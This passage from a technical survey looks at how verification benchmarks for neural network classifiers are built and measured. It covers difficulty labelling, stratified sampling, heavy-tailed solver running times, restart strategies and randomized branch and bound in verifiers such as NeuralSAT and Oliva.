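MIPplanet's average running time also hardly varied with the labels, at 2,241 seconds on the medium queries and 2,251 on the hard ones. The verifier with the learned rule did take longer on the queries labeled hard, averaging 1,577 seconds compared with 592 on the medium ones, probably because it differs from BaBSR only in how it chooses the neuron to split.

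Selecting queries by whether one verifier solved them can make equally good verifiers look different. Suppose two equally good verifiers, A and B, each time out on 20 of 100 queries, and ten of those timeouts are on the same queries. If we keep only the 80 queries that A solved, A has no timeouts and B times out on 12.5%, so B looks worse. If we keep only the 20 that A failed to solve, A times out on all of them and B on half, so B looks much better.

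The same effect probably exaggerates the learned rule's advantage on the hard queries, since BaBSR's slow runs defined that set. On the easy queries, the learned rule halved the average time, from 545 to 273 seconds. This is stronger evidence, because the cutoff at 800 seconds excludes BaBSR's slowest runs. However, the binary search may have favoured radii that are unusually difficult for BaBSR, which would bias this comparison too. Each image has its own radius, so none of these timeout rates measures how the network performs at any fixed radius.

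Bunel and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their digit experiments by choosing images at random and fixing a list of radii in advance, from 0.14 to 0.175 for the larger network. If a benchmark needs difficulty labels, it is better to base them on several verifiers that work in different ways and to leave those verifiers out of the comparison.

### Sampling by running time

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in 2026, also uses one verifier's running times, but follows a published plan. It covers six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN with its standard settings on 10,000 queries per network, with a 1,000-second limit. He then sorted the queries into four bands by running time and drew ten per network.

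| α,β-CROWN's time in the first run | Queries drawn per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10–100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100–1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| timeout | 3 | 18 |

This method, called stratified sampling, ensures that rare, difficult queries appear in a small benchmark. About 5% of the 60,000 original runs timed out, so a random sample of 60 would have contained about three timeouts instead of 18.

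The sampling plan also fixes the survival curve in advance. For α,β-CROWN on the sampled queries, S(t) is 80% at 10 seconds, 60% at 100 and 30% at 1,000, regardless of the networks, so a curve fitted to those points would describe the sampling plan. The CIFAR-100 filter only raises the tail, but sampling by running time also changes its slope.

Weighting the sampled queries can undo this. If a band holds 1,000 queries and the sample contains two of them, each should count as 500. The weights differ widely between networks. The three sampled timeouts represent 132 queries on one network and 1,433 on another. With only two or three queries per band, the weighted estimate for a single network would still be very rough.

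In the competition, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60 queries, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. The selection included 42 queries that α,β-CROWN had already solved and 18 on which it had failed. No other entrant had the assurance of having already solved 42 of the queries. The six-hour cap allowed an average of at most 360 seconds per query, compared with 1,000 seconds in the first run, so α,β-CROWN may not have had enough time to solve some queries in the third band. The 37% of queries that it left unsolved is therefore not its failure rate on these networks.

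The individual times also show how much the bands depend on the verifier. On query 54, NeuralSAT took 14 seconds, α,β-CROWN 69 and vibecheck 246. On query 39, vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds and no other entrant found an answer. The queries appear to be numbered by network and then by band. If so, query 39 was one of α,β-CROWN's original timeouts, and the band meant for the hardest queries included one that vibecheck could answer in seconds.

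### Making easy queries harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen argue that many existing benchmark queries are now too easy or too hard to be informative. Their program, ReluSplitter, creates difficult queries from existing ones by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons.

A simple identity shows why such a rewrite is possible. For any number t,

z = t + max(0, z − t) − max(0, t − z)

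Suppose z always lies between 1 and 3, so a ReLU with input z is stable and outputs z. With t = 2, the right-hand side gives the same output but contains two ReLUs. Their inputs both range from −1 to 1, so the verifier has to handle two unstable neurons instead of none.

The 2026 benchmark mixes original queries from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, with rewritten queries, which get three times the time limit. Because the rewritten queries get more time, comparing the two groups' timeout rates would understate the effect of the rewriting. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck answered all 120 queries, NeuralSAT and ACT answered 108 each, and SuperSimple answered 52. Nguyen also works on NeuralSAT, but this does not seem to have given it a decisive advantage.

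Rewriting will probably hurt verifiers that rely on a single pass of linear bounds, because each new unstable neuron can loosen those bounds. It should favour verifiers that choose their splits well or simplify the network first. A timeout on a rewritten query may be due more to the added neurons than to the original property, so the timeout rate on these queries cannot predict how a verifier will do on networks that people actually train.

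One advantage of rewritten queries over other difficult queries is that the organizers can check a verifier's answer even when no other verifier finishes. The original and rewritten networks compute the same function, so the answer to the easy original also holds for the rewritten query, apart from possible rounding differences.

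## What combinatorial search teaches about heavy tails and restarts

Researchers in combinatorial search studied extreme running times in the 1990s. Their programs look for values of variables that satisfy a list of constraints. A backtracking program sets one variable at a time, works out what that choice forces, and returns to an earlier choice when it reaches a contradiction. Branch and bound on a neural network works much like this, but it sets the signs of unstable neurons instead. Problems with a solution correspond to violated queries, and problems without one correspond to robust queries.

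A handful of "exceptionally hard" problems first puzzled researchers. They came from loosely constrained families in which almost every other problem was easy, yet they took longer to solve than problems from much harder families. Renaming the variables, which changes only the order of the search, often made them easy. The difficulty therefore came from the combination of problem and search order, and studying it meant running the same problem many times in different orders.

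### Ten thousand runs on one problem

Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, reported power-law tails in such repeated runs and believed they were the first to find them in a purely computational setting. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) gives a longer account. Its main test problem is quasigroup completion, which means completing a partly filled N-by-N grid so that each of N symbols appears exactly once in every row and column, like a sudoku without the boxes. The problem is NP-complete, and its difficulty depends on the share of prefilled cells. For grids up to about 20 by 20, the hardest problems have about 42% of their cells prefilled, which is where problems switch from almost all solvable to almost all unsolvable.

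The solvers normally choose the next variable by a score. Gomes and colleagues made them break ties at random. Where ties were rare, they treated every score within a set percentage of the best as a tie. The search stays complete because the solver still tracks which branches it has explored.

They then ran a solver 10,000 times on a single 11-by-11 grid with 30% of its cells filled. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. The median number of backtracks settled at 1 almost immediately, but the mean never did because an occasional run took so long that it outweighed all the earlier ones.

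To estimate the exponent a in S(t) ≈ Ct^(−a), they used roughly the slowest 30% of the runs. They stopped most experiments at a million backtracks, so some of the counts were censored. If r runs finish beyond a threshold x₀, with counts x₁ to x_r, and u more runs never finish, their maximum-likelihood estimate is

a = r / (sum of ln(x_i / x₀) + u × ln(x_max / x₀))

where x_max is the largest count among the finished runs. With the time limit in place of x_max, this is the calculation that gave an exponent of 0.13 for vibecheck's slow CIFAR-100 queries.

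| Problem | Estimated a |
|---|---|
| Quasigroup, 11 × 11, 30% filled | 0.47 |
| Quasigroup, 15 × 15, 30% filled | 0.32 |
| Quasigroup, 15 × 15, 40% filled | 0.15 |
| Quasigroup, 30 × 30, 55% filled, stronger propagation | 0.39 |
| School timetabling | 0.22 |
| Logistics planning, solver Satz | 0.36 |
| Logistics planning, solver Relsat | 0.67 |
| Register allocation in a compiler | 0.10 |

After 1,000 backtracks, 20% of the timetabling runs were unfinished. With an exponent of 0.22, a thousandfold increase in backtracks should divide this share by about 4.5, leaving 4.4%. The measured share after a million backtracks was 5%.

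All eight exponents are below 1, the range in which a power law has an infinite mean. The search trees are finite, but so large that the runs never came close to exhausting them. Over the measured range, the average behaved as the power law predicts. With exponent a, the longest of n runs is typically about n^(1/a) long, so the average of n runs grows roughly as n^(1/a − 1). For the 11-by-11 grid, ten times as many runs would raise the average about fourteenfold.

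Heavy tails appeared on most of the larger solvable problems but on none of the unsolvable ones. A gamma distribution best fitted the backtrack counts for one unsolvable quasigroup problem, and a normal distribution best fitted those for another. Heavy tails may therefore also be absent for robust queries in neural network verification, which have no counterexample to find.

Better search methods made the tails lighter but did not reliably remove them. Relsat, which analyses each contradiction and learns from it, had a larger exponent, and so a lighter tail, than Satz on the same planning problem. Stronger propagation, which works out more consequences of each choice, removed the heavy tail on small quasigroups because it solved them with almost no search, but the heavy tail returned on 30-by-30 grids.

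Hoos (1999), in *Heavy-Tailed Behaviour in Randomised Systematic Search Algorithms for SAT?*, measured a randomized version of Satz on problems from several domains. The running-time distributions had several peaks, but none had a heavy tail by the definition of Gomes and colleagues, which requires a power law with a < 2. Cohen and Beck (2018), in *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning*, did find heavy tails in a different kind of search, heuristic planning, mostly on problems that were easy on average.

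### How a search tree produces a power law

A bad early choice can lead a backtracking program into a part of the tree that contains no solution. The program must search that whole part before it can correct the mistake. Deep mistakes are rarer than shallow ones, but they take far longer to correct. Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001) introduced abstract tree models of this kind in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, and a short calculation shows where the power law comes from.

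Suppose that a run starts with a mistake of depth at least n with probability p^n, and that a mistake of depth n costs b^n steps, where p is less than 1 and b is greater than 1. A run lasts longer than t steps if its mistake is deeper than ln t / ln b. Ignoring the rounding to whole levels,

S(t) ≈ p^(ln t / ln b) = t^(−a), with a = ln(1/p) / ln(b)

The exponentials in the probability and the cost combine to give a power law. Depth n contributes (1 − p)p^n × b^n to the mean, so the mean is finite only if pb < 1, or equivalently a > 1. The variance depends on the square of the cost, so it is finite only if pb² < 1, or a > 2. If each extra level doubles the cost (b = 2), the mean is infinite whenever each level is at least half as likely as the one before.

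In *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005) tested this explanation on random constraint problems. They recorded the depth of every solution-free subtree the program entered and how much work it took to search. They ran every search to the end to avoid censoring, so they could only use small problems.

One problem had 20 variables with eight possible values each. Each extra level of depth made a subtree about two-thirds as likely and 4.8 times as much work to search. The formula gives a = 0.26, and the exponent measured directly from the backtrack counts was 0.27. On a second problem, the prediction was 0.439 and the measurement 0.443. The model includes only one bad subtree per run, so it gives a lower bound on S(t), but the bound was close on these two problems.

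The heavy tails disappeared as the constraints became tighter. On tightly constrained problems, the depths no longer followed an exponential distribution, and nearly all runs were long. Some of the longest runs on loosely constrained problems were even longer than these, because a program takes a long time to detect a wrong choice when there are few constraints. More efficient programs had heavy tails over a wider range of problems, extending closer to the hardest region.

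When timing a verifier, it is useful to log subtree sizes for each seed. In this model, running times on a query are heavy-tailed across seeds only if those sizes vary widely and small ones are common enough to give some quick runs. If every seed leads to a tree of about the same size, a slow query is hard regardless of the seed.

### Backdoor variables

The model describes the unlucky runs. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) introduced the backdoor to explain the lucky ones. A backdoor is defined relative to a fast sub-solver, a procedure that runs in polynomial time and either settles a problem or gives up. A set of variables is a backdoor if some assignment of values to them lets the sub-solver find a solution to the rest of the problem. It is a strong backdoor if, for every assignment, the sub-solver either finds a solution to the rest or proves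 that none exists.

For problems without a solution, only strong backdoors apply. In the toy network from the first section, neurons B and C are a strong backdoor of size two if the crude bound serves as the sub-solver. Once the verifier splits on whether each is on or off, the crude bound proves all four cases without a split on A.

Williams and colleagues looked for ordinary backdoors by recording how few variables Satz had to set before its fast simplification found a solution.

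| Problem | Variables | Backdoor found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | 6,783 | 12 |
| Circuit synthesis (3-bit adder) | 8,704 | 53 |
| pipe_01 | 7,736 | 23 |
| Quasigroup qg_30_1 | 1,235 | 14 |
| Quasigroup qg_35_1 | 1,597 | 15 |

Twelve yes-or-no variables have only 4,096 combinations of values. Finding the right twelve among 6,783 is hard, but a solver's rule for choosing variables may pick them early. Suppose the rule picks a backdoor variable half the time, and the solver guesses its value correctly half the time. The solver then sets all k backdoor variables correctly, without a wrong step, with probability 4^(−k). If k is log₂ n for a problem with n variables, that probability is 1/n², so about n² short attempts are enough on average. Williams and colleagues prove more generally that a restart strategy solves the problem in polynomial time if the backdoor has logarithmic size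 and the variable rule succeeds with constant probability. They also prove that small backdoors can cause heavy-tailed running times in a solver that doesn't restart.

Not all problems have small backdoors. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) reports that backdoors seem to contain about 30% of the variables in random 3-SAT, where each constraint is a random clause of three literals (variables or their negations). With 1,000 variables, a backdoor would contain about 300, and runs that set all of them correctly by chance would be too rare for waiting to be practical.

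### The expected time with a restart cutoff

Let T be the random running time of one attempt. Suppose that the program abandons each attempt after c steps and starts again with a new seed. An attempt takes min(T, c) steps, and with probability P(T > c) the program is then back where it began. The expected total time m therefore satisfies

m = E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) × m

and solving for m gives

m = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

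In the tree model with b = 2 and p = 1/2, a run lasts 1 step with probability 1/2, 2 steps with probability 1/4, 4 steps with probability 1/8 and so on, so T = 2^i with probability 2^−(i+1). Each of the infinitely many possible lengths contributes 1/2 to the mean, so the mean without restarts is infinite.

| Cutoff c | E[min(T, c)] | P(T ≤ c) | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
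| 2 | 1.5 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 7/8 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 15/16 | 2.67 |
| 1,024 | 6 | nearly 1 | 6.00 |
| none | infinite | 1 | infinite |

In this example, a cutoff 500 times too long only triples the expected time. A poor cutoff can slow the search more on real problems. Gomes and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on logistics.d, a planning problem about moving packages between cities by truck and aeroplane.

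| Cutoff (backtracks) | Attempts that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | over 300,000 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The formula matches these measurements. At the best cutoff, 16 backtracks, about 0.9% of attempts succeed and almost every attempt uses all 16, so the expected total is about 16/0.009, or 1,780 backtracks. Because this cutoff is far below the median running time and so rarely succeeds, nobody could guess it from a typical run. Lowering the cutoff from 16 to 4 multiplies the total by about 80, while raising it from 16 to 250 multiplies the total by seven.

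The original deterministic Satz took 108 minutes on this problem, while the randomized version with restarts averaged 95 seconds. On a circuit-synthesis problem, the deterministic solver had not finished after 24 hours, while the version with restarts averaged 165 seconds. On a block-stacking problem with no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

A heavy tail is not strictly necessary. If half of all attempts take 10 seconds and the other half take 1,000, the mean is 505 seconds, but restarting after 10 seconds reduces it to 20. So the distributions with several peaks that Hoos found could still reward restarts. When the mean is finite, rearranging the formula gives an exact test:

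restarting at c lowers the mean if E[T − c | T > c] > E[T]

Restarting helps when an unfinished run needs more time on average than a fresh one. If running times are exponentially distributed, the two averages are always equal, so restarts neither help nor hurt. If the distribution is long-tailed, the expected remaining time grows without limit as the run goes on. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) prove that some restart cutoff then always lowers the mean running time. Long-tailed distributions include the log-normal as well as power laws. The gain may be small, however, and it depends on choosing the right cutoff.

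Benchmarks usually count timeouts rather than average running times. With a restart cutoff c and a time limit L that is a multiple of c, a timeout occurs only if all L/c attempts fail, which has probability S(c)^(L/c). In the doubling example with a limit of 16 steps, one uninterrupted run times out with probability 1/32. A cutoff of 4 lowers that to 1/4,096. Gomes and colleagues saw a similar drop on a 20-by-20 quasigroup with 5% of its cells filled. After 300 backtracks in total, about 70% of uninterrupted runs had failed, compared with about 0.01% when the solver restarted after every four backtracks. Each four-backtrack attempt must have succeeded about 12% of the time.

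### Restarting without knowing the distribution

If we know the distribution of T, the best strategy is to use one fixed cutoff, the value of c that minimizes the formula. For a new problem we rarely know it, and measuring it would take longer than solving the problem. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman gave a fixed list of cutoffs that works for any distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

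In the Luby sequence, every time the program has completed two runs of the same length, it does one run of twice that length. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time, eight steps. If the best fixed cutoff is one of k lengths in use, the program spends about 1/k of its time on it, and k grows only logarithmically with the length of the longest run. This is the idea behind the guarantee that the Luby sequence takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ for large ℓ, where ℓ is the expected time with the best fixed cutoff.

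On the doubling example, the sequence takes 2.001 steps on average, against an optimum of 2, but that example suits it because the best cutoff is 1. On logistics.d, runs of one or two backtracks almost never succeed, so half or more of the early effort is wasted. Gomes and colleagues found that the sequence often took too long to reach useful run lengths. One remedy is to multiply every cutoff by a larger unit, which requires choosing the unit. Toby Walsh proposed making each cutoff a fixed multiple of the previous one, which reaches long runs much sooner.

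The guarantee also assumes unlimited time, but a verifier may have only 100 seconds left, along with some earlier results on similar queries. The strategy with the lowest expected running time may not produce the fewest timeouts.

Increasing the cutoffs also keeps the program complete. A program that always restarts from scratch after c steps will never finish a problem whose shortest proof needs more than c steps. If the cutoffs keep growing, some attempt will eventually have enough time.

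### When restarts waste time

Restarts can't find a short run on a problem with no short proof. Suppose a run takes between 1,000 and 1,200 steps, with every length equally likely. The mean is 1,100 steps. Restarting after 1,100 steps cuts off half the runs and raises the expected total to 2,150, while with a cutoff below 1,000 no run ever finishes. The unsolvable quasigroup problems, whose running times are nearly normally distributed, are close to this case.

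Some problems without a solution may behave differently. The order of the splits can change the size of a proof, and Gomes and Walsh cite a proof that some families of planning problems have strong backdoors of logarithmic size. A solver that happened to split on those variables first would finish early even if it had to rule out every case. Finding out whether running times differ enough between seeds to matter requires repeated runs that finish, on each kind of problem.

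Restarts can also hurt on problems that do have solutions. *Counting-Based Search* (Pesant, Quimper and Zanarini, 2012) compared rules for choosing the next variable and its value on eight kinds of problem, and tested some of them with restarts. On Market Split, which asks for a set of yes-or-no choices that makes several weighted sums equal their targets, restarts reportedly made every rule worse. A plausible reason is that a weighted sum rules out very little until most of its variables have values, so a few good early choices don't lead quickly to a solution.

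Modern SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula has a solution, restart often, but their success is weaker evidence for the heavy-tail explanation than it seems. These solvers turn each contradiction into a clause, a constraint that rules out the combination of choices that caused it, and they keep these clauses when they restart. The running time of the next attempt is therefore not a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the formula for the expected time does not apply. Even a deterministic solver takes a different path after a restart, because it now has more clauses.

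Keeping clauses also gives restarts a benefit that doesn't depend on luck. A solver deep in the tree is still bound by choices it made near the top, when it had learned fewer clauses. A restart lets it make those choices again using all the clauses it has learned. That could save time even if repeated runs from scratch all took about equally long. Learning may also affect the tail. Lorenz and Wörz review a study of such solvers, which concluded that adding new clauses to a formula tends to make the running times long-tailed. Separating the two effects would require comparing restarts that keep the clauses with restarts that delete them.

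These differences matter when we apply the theory to neural network verifiers. The formula fits a verifier that discards its open subproblems and bounds when it restarts, but a verifier that keeps them is closer to a SAT solver.

### A logical formula as a neural network

Between SAT and neural network verification there is also a literal connection, because a ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT formula. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals, and a solution makes at least one literal true in every clause. To encode it, give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A literal ℓ has the value x_i, or 1 − x_i if it is negated. Assuming that each clause uses three different variables, one possible margin is

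margin = sum over clauses of max(0, 1 − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − ℓ₃) + sum over variables of (x_i − max(0, 2x_i − 1)) − 0.5

The first sum penalizes broken clauses. The second adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Without it, setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every clause.

If the formula has a solution, both sums are zero at that solution, so the margin is −0.5 and the query is violated. If it has no solution, take any point in the box and let d be its total distance from the nearest point with only 0s and 1s. That nearest point leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. At the original point, the literals of this clause add up to at most d, so the first sum is at least 1 − d. The second sum is exactly d. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 everywhere in the box, and the query is robust.

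Splitting on the neuron max(0, 2x_i − 1) separates x_i above 0.5 from x_i below 0.5, which amounts to setting the variable to true or false. Once the verifier has split the neuron for every variable, a linear program can find the minimum margin exactly, because the remaining clause neurons can only increase the margin. The variable neurons are therefore a strong backdoor, and branch and bound on them closely resembles a backtracking search on the formula.

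This encoding shows that verification queries can be as hard as 3-SAT formulas, and that a randomized verifier's running time could be heavy-tailed when the encoded formula produces a heavy tail. It gives no reason to expect the same from queries about images, where the network is trained rather than built from a list of clauses.

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of this type, SAT ReLU, with 100 queries. In 2026, four verifiers answered all of them, so their results contain no timeouts from which to estimate a tail. Each query was run only once, so the results also can't be used to measure how much the time varies across seeds. A direct test could use larger formulas from families on which SAT researchers have already measured heavy tails, with many runs per formula.

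## Restarting and randomizing a neural network verifier

Restarts can help a verifier only if chance strongly affects its running time on a single query. Rerunning a few of the queries it left unsolved, each with several seeds and a longer time limit, can show whether this is the case. Restarts may help if the times vary widely on the same query, but they can't if each query takes about the same time with every seed, even if the times differ between queries.

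Suppose the original limit was 100 seconds, and we rerun five unsolved queries with five seeds each for up to 1,000 seconds, which takes at most seven hours. Five of the 25 runs finish after 200 seconds, five finish after 600, and the other 15 time out. These results could be spread across the five queries in two very different ways.

| Query | Spread within queries (s) | Spread between queries (s) |
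|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 600, 1,000+, 1,000+, 1,000+ | 200 with every seed |
| 2 | 200, 600, 1,000+, 1,000+, 1,000+ | 600 with every seed |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 200, 600, 1,000+, 1,000+, 1,000+ | 1,000+ with every seed |

If the verifier restarts every 200 seconds, it can make five attempts in 1,000 seconds. In the middle column, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/5, so the verifier answers a query with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, compared with 40% for one uninterrupted run. It would answer 3.4 of the five queries on average instead of two. In the right-hand column, restarts reduce the number of answers from two to one, because query 2 needs 600 uninterrupted seconds. A survival plot of all 25 times would look the same for both columns.

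Real results will usually fall in between. If the slowest run on a query takes at most twice as long as the fastest, restarts cannot lower the mean time. No run can finish if the cutoff is shorter than the fastest run. With a longer cutoff, any run that is stopped would have needed no more additional time to finish than the fastest new run takes from the start.

A few seeds can miss rare successes. If ten runs all fail, the chance of success per run could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% interval). On the planning problem in the previous section, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded at the best cutoff, so ten runs with different seeds would probably all have failed. A larger number of short runs is therefore worth adding. Repeating one seed shows how much the times vary for reasons other than the seed, such as a busy machine.

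### Varying a verifier that has no seed

A seed may affect only part of a verifier. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested four verifiers and found that only α,β-CROWN accepted a seed. If the seed affects only the starting points of the attack, running the verifier with ten seeds gives no information about the effect of the order of the splits.

Research on mixed-integer programming, which optimizes a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers, offers a way around this. Mixed-integer programming solvers also use branch and bound, and rewriting a problem in an equivalent form can change their running times. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) explains that reordering the rows and columns of the constraints can change how a deterministic solver breaks ties or which of several equally good solutions it picks. *When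 Solvers Get Moody* (2026) adds rounding as a cause, and concludes from earlier studies that one run is not enough to measure a solver's performance.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but may change how the verifier breaks ties and rounds numbers. If the running times hardly change, randomly choosing between neurons with similar scores is a stronger test.

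Another option is to reduce the variation instead of exploiting it. A mixed-integer solver starts branching from one of several equally good solutions to a linear program. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) proposes choosing that solution deliberately. On one artificial problem, this lowered a measure of variability by 67% over 1,000 pairs of runs and never produced a larger search tree than the solver's default. Verifiers that use such a solver, such as MIPplanet, may inherit its variability.

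### How NeuralSAT restarts

NeuralSAT restarts its search during a run but keeps some of what it has learned. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) based it on modern SAT solvers in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. It treats the sign of each neuron as a yes-or-no variable and looks for a combination of signs that allows a counterexample. When its bounds rule out a combination, it learns a clause from the contradiction, as SAT solvers do.

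In the toy network from the first section, with neurons A, B and C, the bound rules out a counterexample with A off, so NeuralSAT would store the clause "A is on". If it later ruled out the case where all three are on, it would store "at least one of A, B and C is off".

In the experiments, NeuralSAT restarted once a search had explored 300 branches or run for 50 seconds. It then discarded all its decisions and their consequences and started again with a different order of splits, keeping only the learned clauses, which hold for any order. If the new search on the toy network begins by turning B on, the two clauses together force C off, so NeuralSAT can skip the case with C on without computing a bound.

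Duong and colleagues allowed at most three restarts per query, so the fourth search could use all the remaining time. If the 50 seconds count from the start of each search, the first three searches took at most 150 of the 1,800 seconds allowed. By contrast, hundreds of short attempts worked best on the planning problem.

Duong and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 robust queries, after removing those that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 queries with restarts and 38 without, though restarts made it slightly slower on the easiest ones. The median number of splitting decisions fell by only 9%, so most of the gain may come from a minority of queries on which restarts saved much more work. α,β-CROWN proved all 60 without clause learning or restarts.

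*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) reports a second comparison, using a verifier called VeriStable that builds on NeuralSAT. VeriStable explores many branches in parallel and can also "stabilize" neurons by computing tighter bounds that show their signs are fixed. The test used 51 robust queries with a limit of 900 seconds, and the mean times count each timeout as 900 seconds.

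| Version | Answered without restarts | Answered with restarts | Mean time without restarts (s) | Mean time with restarts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel search | 14 | 17 | 713 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilization | 38 | 48 | 431 | 330 |

In the first row, restarts increased both the number of answers and the mean time. The three extra answers can only have lowered the mean, because without restarts those queries counted as 900 seconds each. Restarts must therefore have slowed down other queries. If the 14 queries answered without restarts are among the 17 answered with them, their average time rose from about 220 seconds to at least 320. The paper instead attributes the longer mean time to the three extra answers, whose times include the time spent before the restarts.

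With stabilization, the gain was larger, but the easier queries were still slower. When the answers are sorted by time, the version with restarts is slower for the first 23 and faster after that. A verifier should therefore give the easy queries time to finish before it restarts.

### Would restarts help without learned clauses?

Duong and colleagues argue that restarts are unlikely to help verifiers that do not learn clauses, because a restart would only change the order of the search and carry no information forward. They did not test this. Every version in both comparisons learns clauses, so the results show only the effect of adding restarts to clause learning. Testing the claim would require four versions of the same verifier, one for each combination of restarts and clause learning being on or off.

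The claim is plausible for robust queries, where a plain restart saves time only if the new order of splits leads to a much smaller tree. Papers seem to disagree about how much the order matters. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues say in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) that the order makes little difference on average when no counterexample exists. Swisa and Katz warn in *Learning to Split* (2025) that a poor order can create exponentially many subproblems. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues solved up to 57% more queries by looking ahead before choosing a split.

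Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "order". Wu and colleagues are discussing which half of a split to explore first, whereas the other two papers are about which neuron to split. Of the two, only the choice of neuron changes the size of a proof in plain branch and bound.

Even so, the success of a better splitting rule doesn't show that random restarts would help. A good rule consistently produces smaller trees, but restarts help only if a random change has a reasonable chance of beating the rule's choice by a wide margin. If random orders are usually worse than the rule's, restarting will waste time even though the order matters a great deal. Testing this would require proving the same queries repeatedly in different orders and comparing the tree sizes.

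The argument against plain restarts is much weaker for violated queries, because a search can find a counterexample without clauses from earlier attempts. Neither comparison included a violated query, so their results don't contradict this.

### Oliva's randomized search

The best evidence on randomized branch and bound comes from Oliva, a verifier by Zhang and colleagues. It scores each subproblem by how likely it is to contain a counterexample, based on its depth in the tree and how far its bound is below zero. The greedy version always follows the branch with the higher score. The randomized version uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices at first and fewer as a "temperature" T falls.

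At each split it has already explored, the randomized version computes exp(−d/T), where d is the difference between the scores of the two branches. With that probability it picks a branch by a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the higher score. T starts at 1 and falls by 1% in each round. If the scores differ by 0.2, the verifier takes the lower-scoring branch 41% of the time at the start, 29% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 300. The seed therefore mostly affects the early part of the search.

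Zhang and colleagues ran the randomized version five times on each of 690 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and compared it with the greedy version. Most of its running times were between half and twice the greedy version's. In some comparisons, the randomized version also answered queries in 100 to 600 seconds that were difficult for the greedy version.

One randomized run answered 11 queries that the greedy version missed, but it missed 40 that the greedy version answered. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many queries at least one of the five runs answered, which would show how much repeated attempts add.

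Both versions gained most of their advantage over ordinary branch and bound on violated queries. On robust queries they were about as fast as branch and bound. Restarting Oliva is therefore a way to look for counterexamples, and is unlikely to speed up proofs.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the randomized version with ABONN, which always explores the tree by the same policy. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABONN, which favors promising branches but gives a bonus to those it has explored less. On 34 violated queries, ABONN failed on many of the slow ones, while repeated runs of Oliva found counterexamples. On one query, ABONN still failed after more than 1,000 seconds. These results favor restarts, but several runs of Oliva had more chances to find a counterexample than one run of ABONN, and the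 two verifiers use different search rules.

### α,β-CROWN over five seeds

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five seeds on two small networks from SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. On one network, the share of hidden counterexamples that the verifier found ranged from 55.6% to 66.7%. Each network has at most ten queries with hidden counterexamples, so the percentages must correspond to five and six out of nine, a difference of one query.

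The network's ordinary queries, which have no planted counterexample, all timed out under every seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small variation in the other results to the random starting points of the PGD attack, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a different order of splits would have prevented these timeouts.

On the other network, every seed gave the same results, but some of them were wrong. When α,β-CROWN split neurons, a bug in its bound computation made it report every query with a hidden counterexample as proved. Comparing seeds could not reveal this error because it occurred under all of them. The developers have since fixed the bug.

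Changing how the verifier splits the problem had a larger effect than changing the seed. On two networks with sigmoid activations, α,β-CROWN found none of the 11 hidden counterexamples when it split neurons. Judging from the published averages, it found four when it split the input box instead. These networks have only 25 or 75 inputs, which suits input splitting.

### Restarting the attack

Restarting an adversarial attack is simpler than restarting branch and bound, because each attempt is short and restarting discards no partial proof. If each start finds a counterexample with probability 1%, then 100 independent starts find one 63% of the time and 300 find one 95% of the time.

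After many restarts have failed, further ones quickly become less useful. SoundnessBench counts a counterexample as hidden only if 1,000 PGD starts of 5,000 steps each fail to find it, as does AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. If PGD found a counterexample in 0.3% of starts, all 1,000 would miss it only about 5% of the time, so most of the hidden ones are probably harder to find than that. On one network with a radius of 0.5, the hidden counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 away from a correctly classified point.

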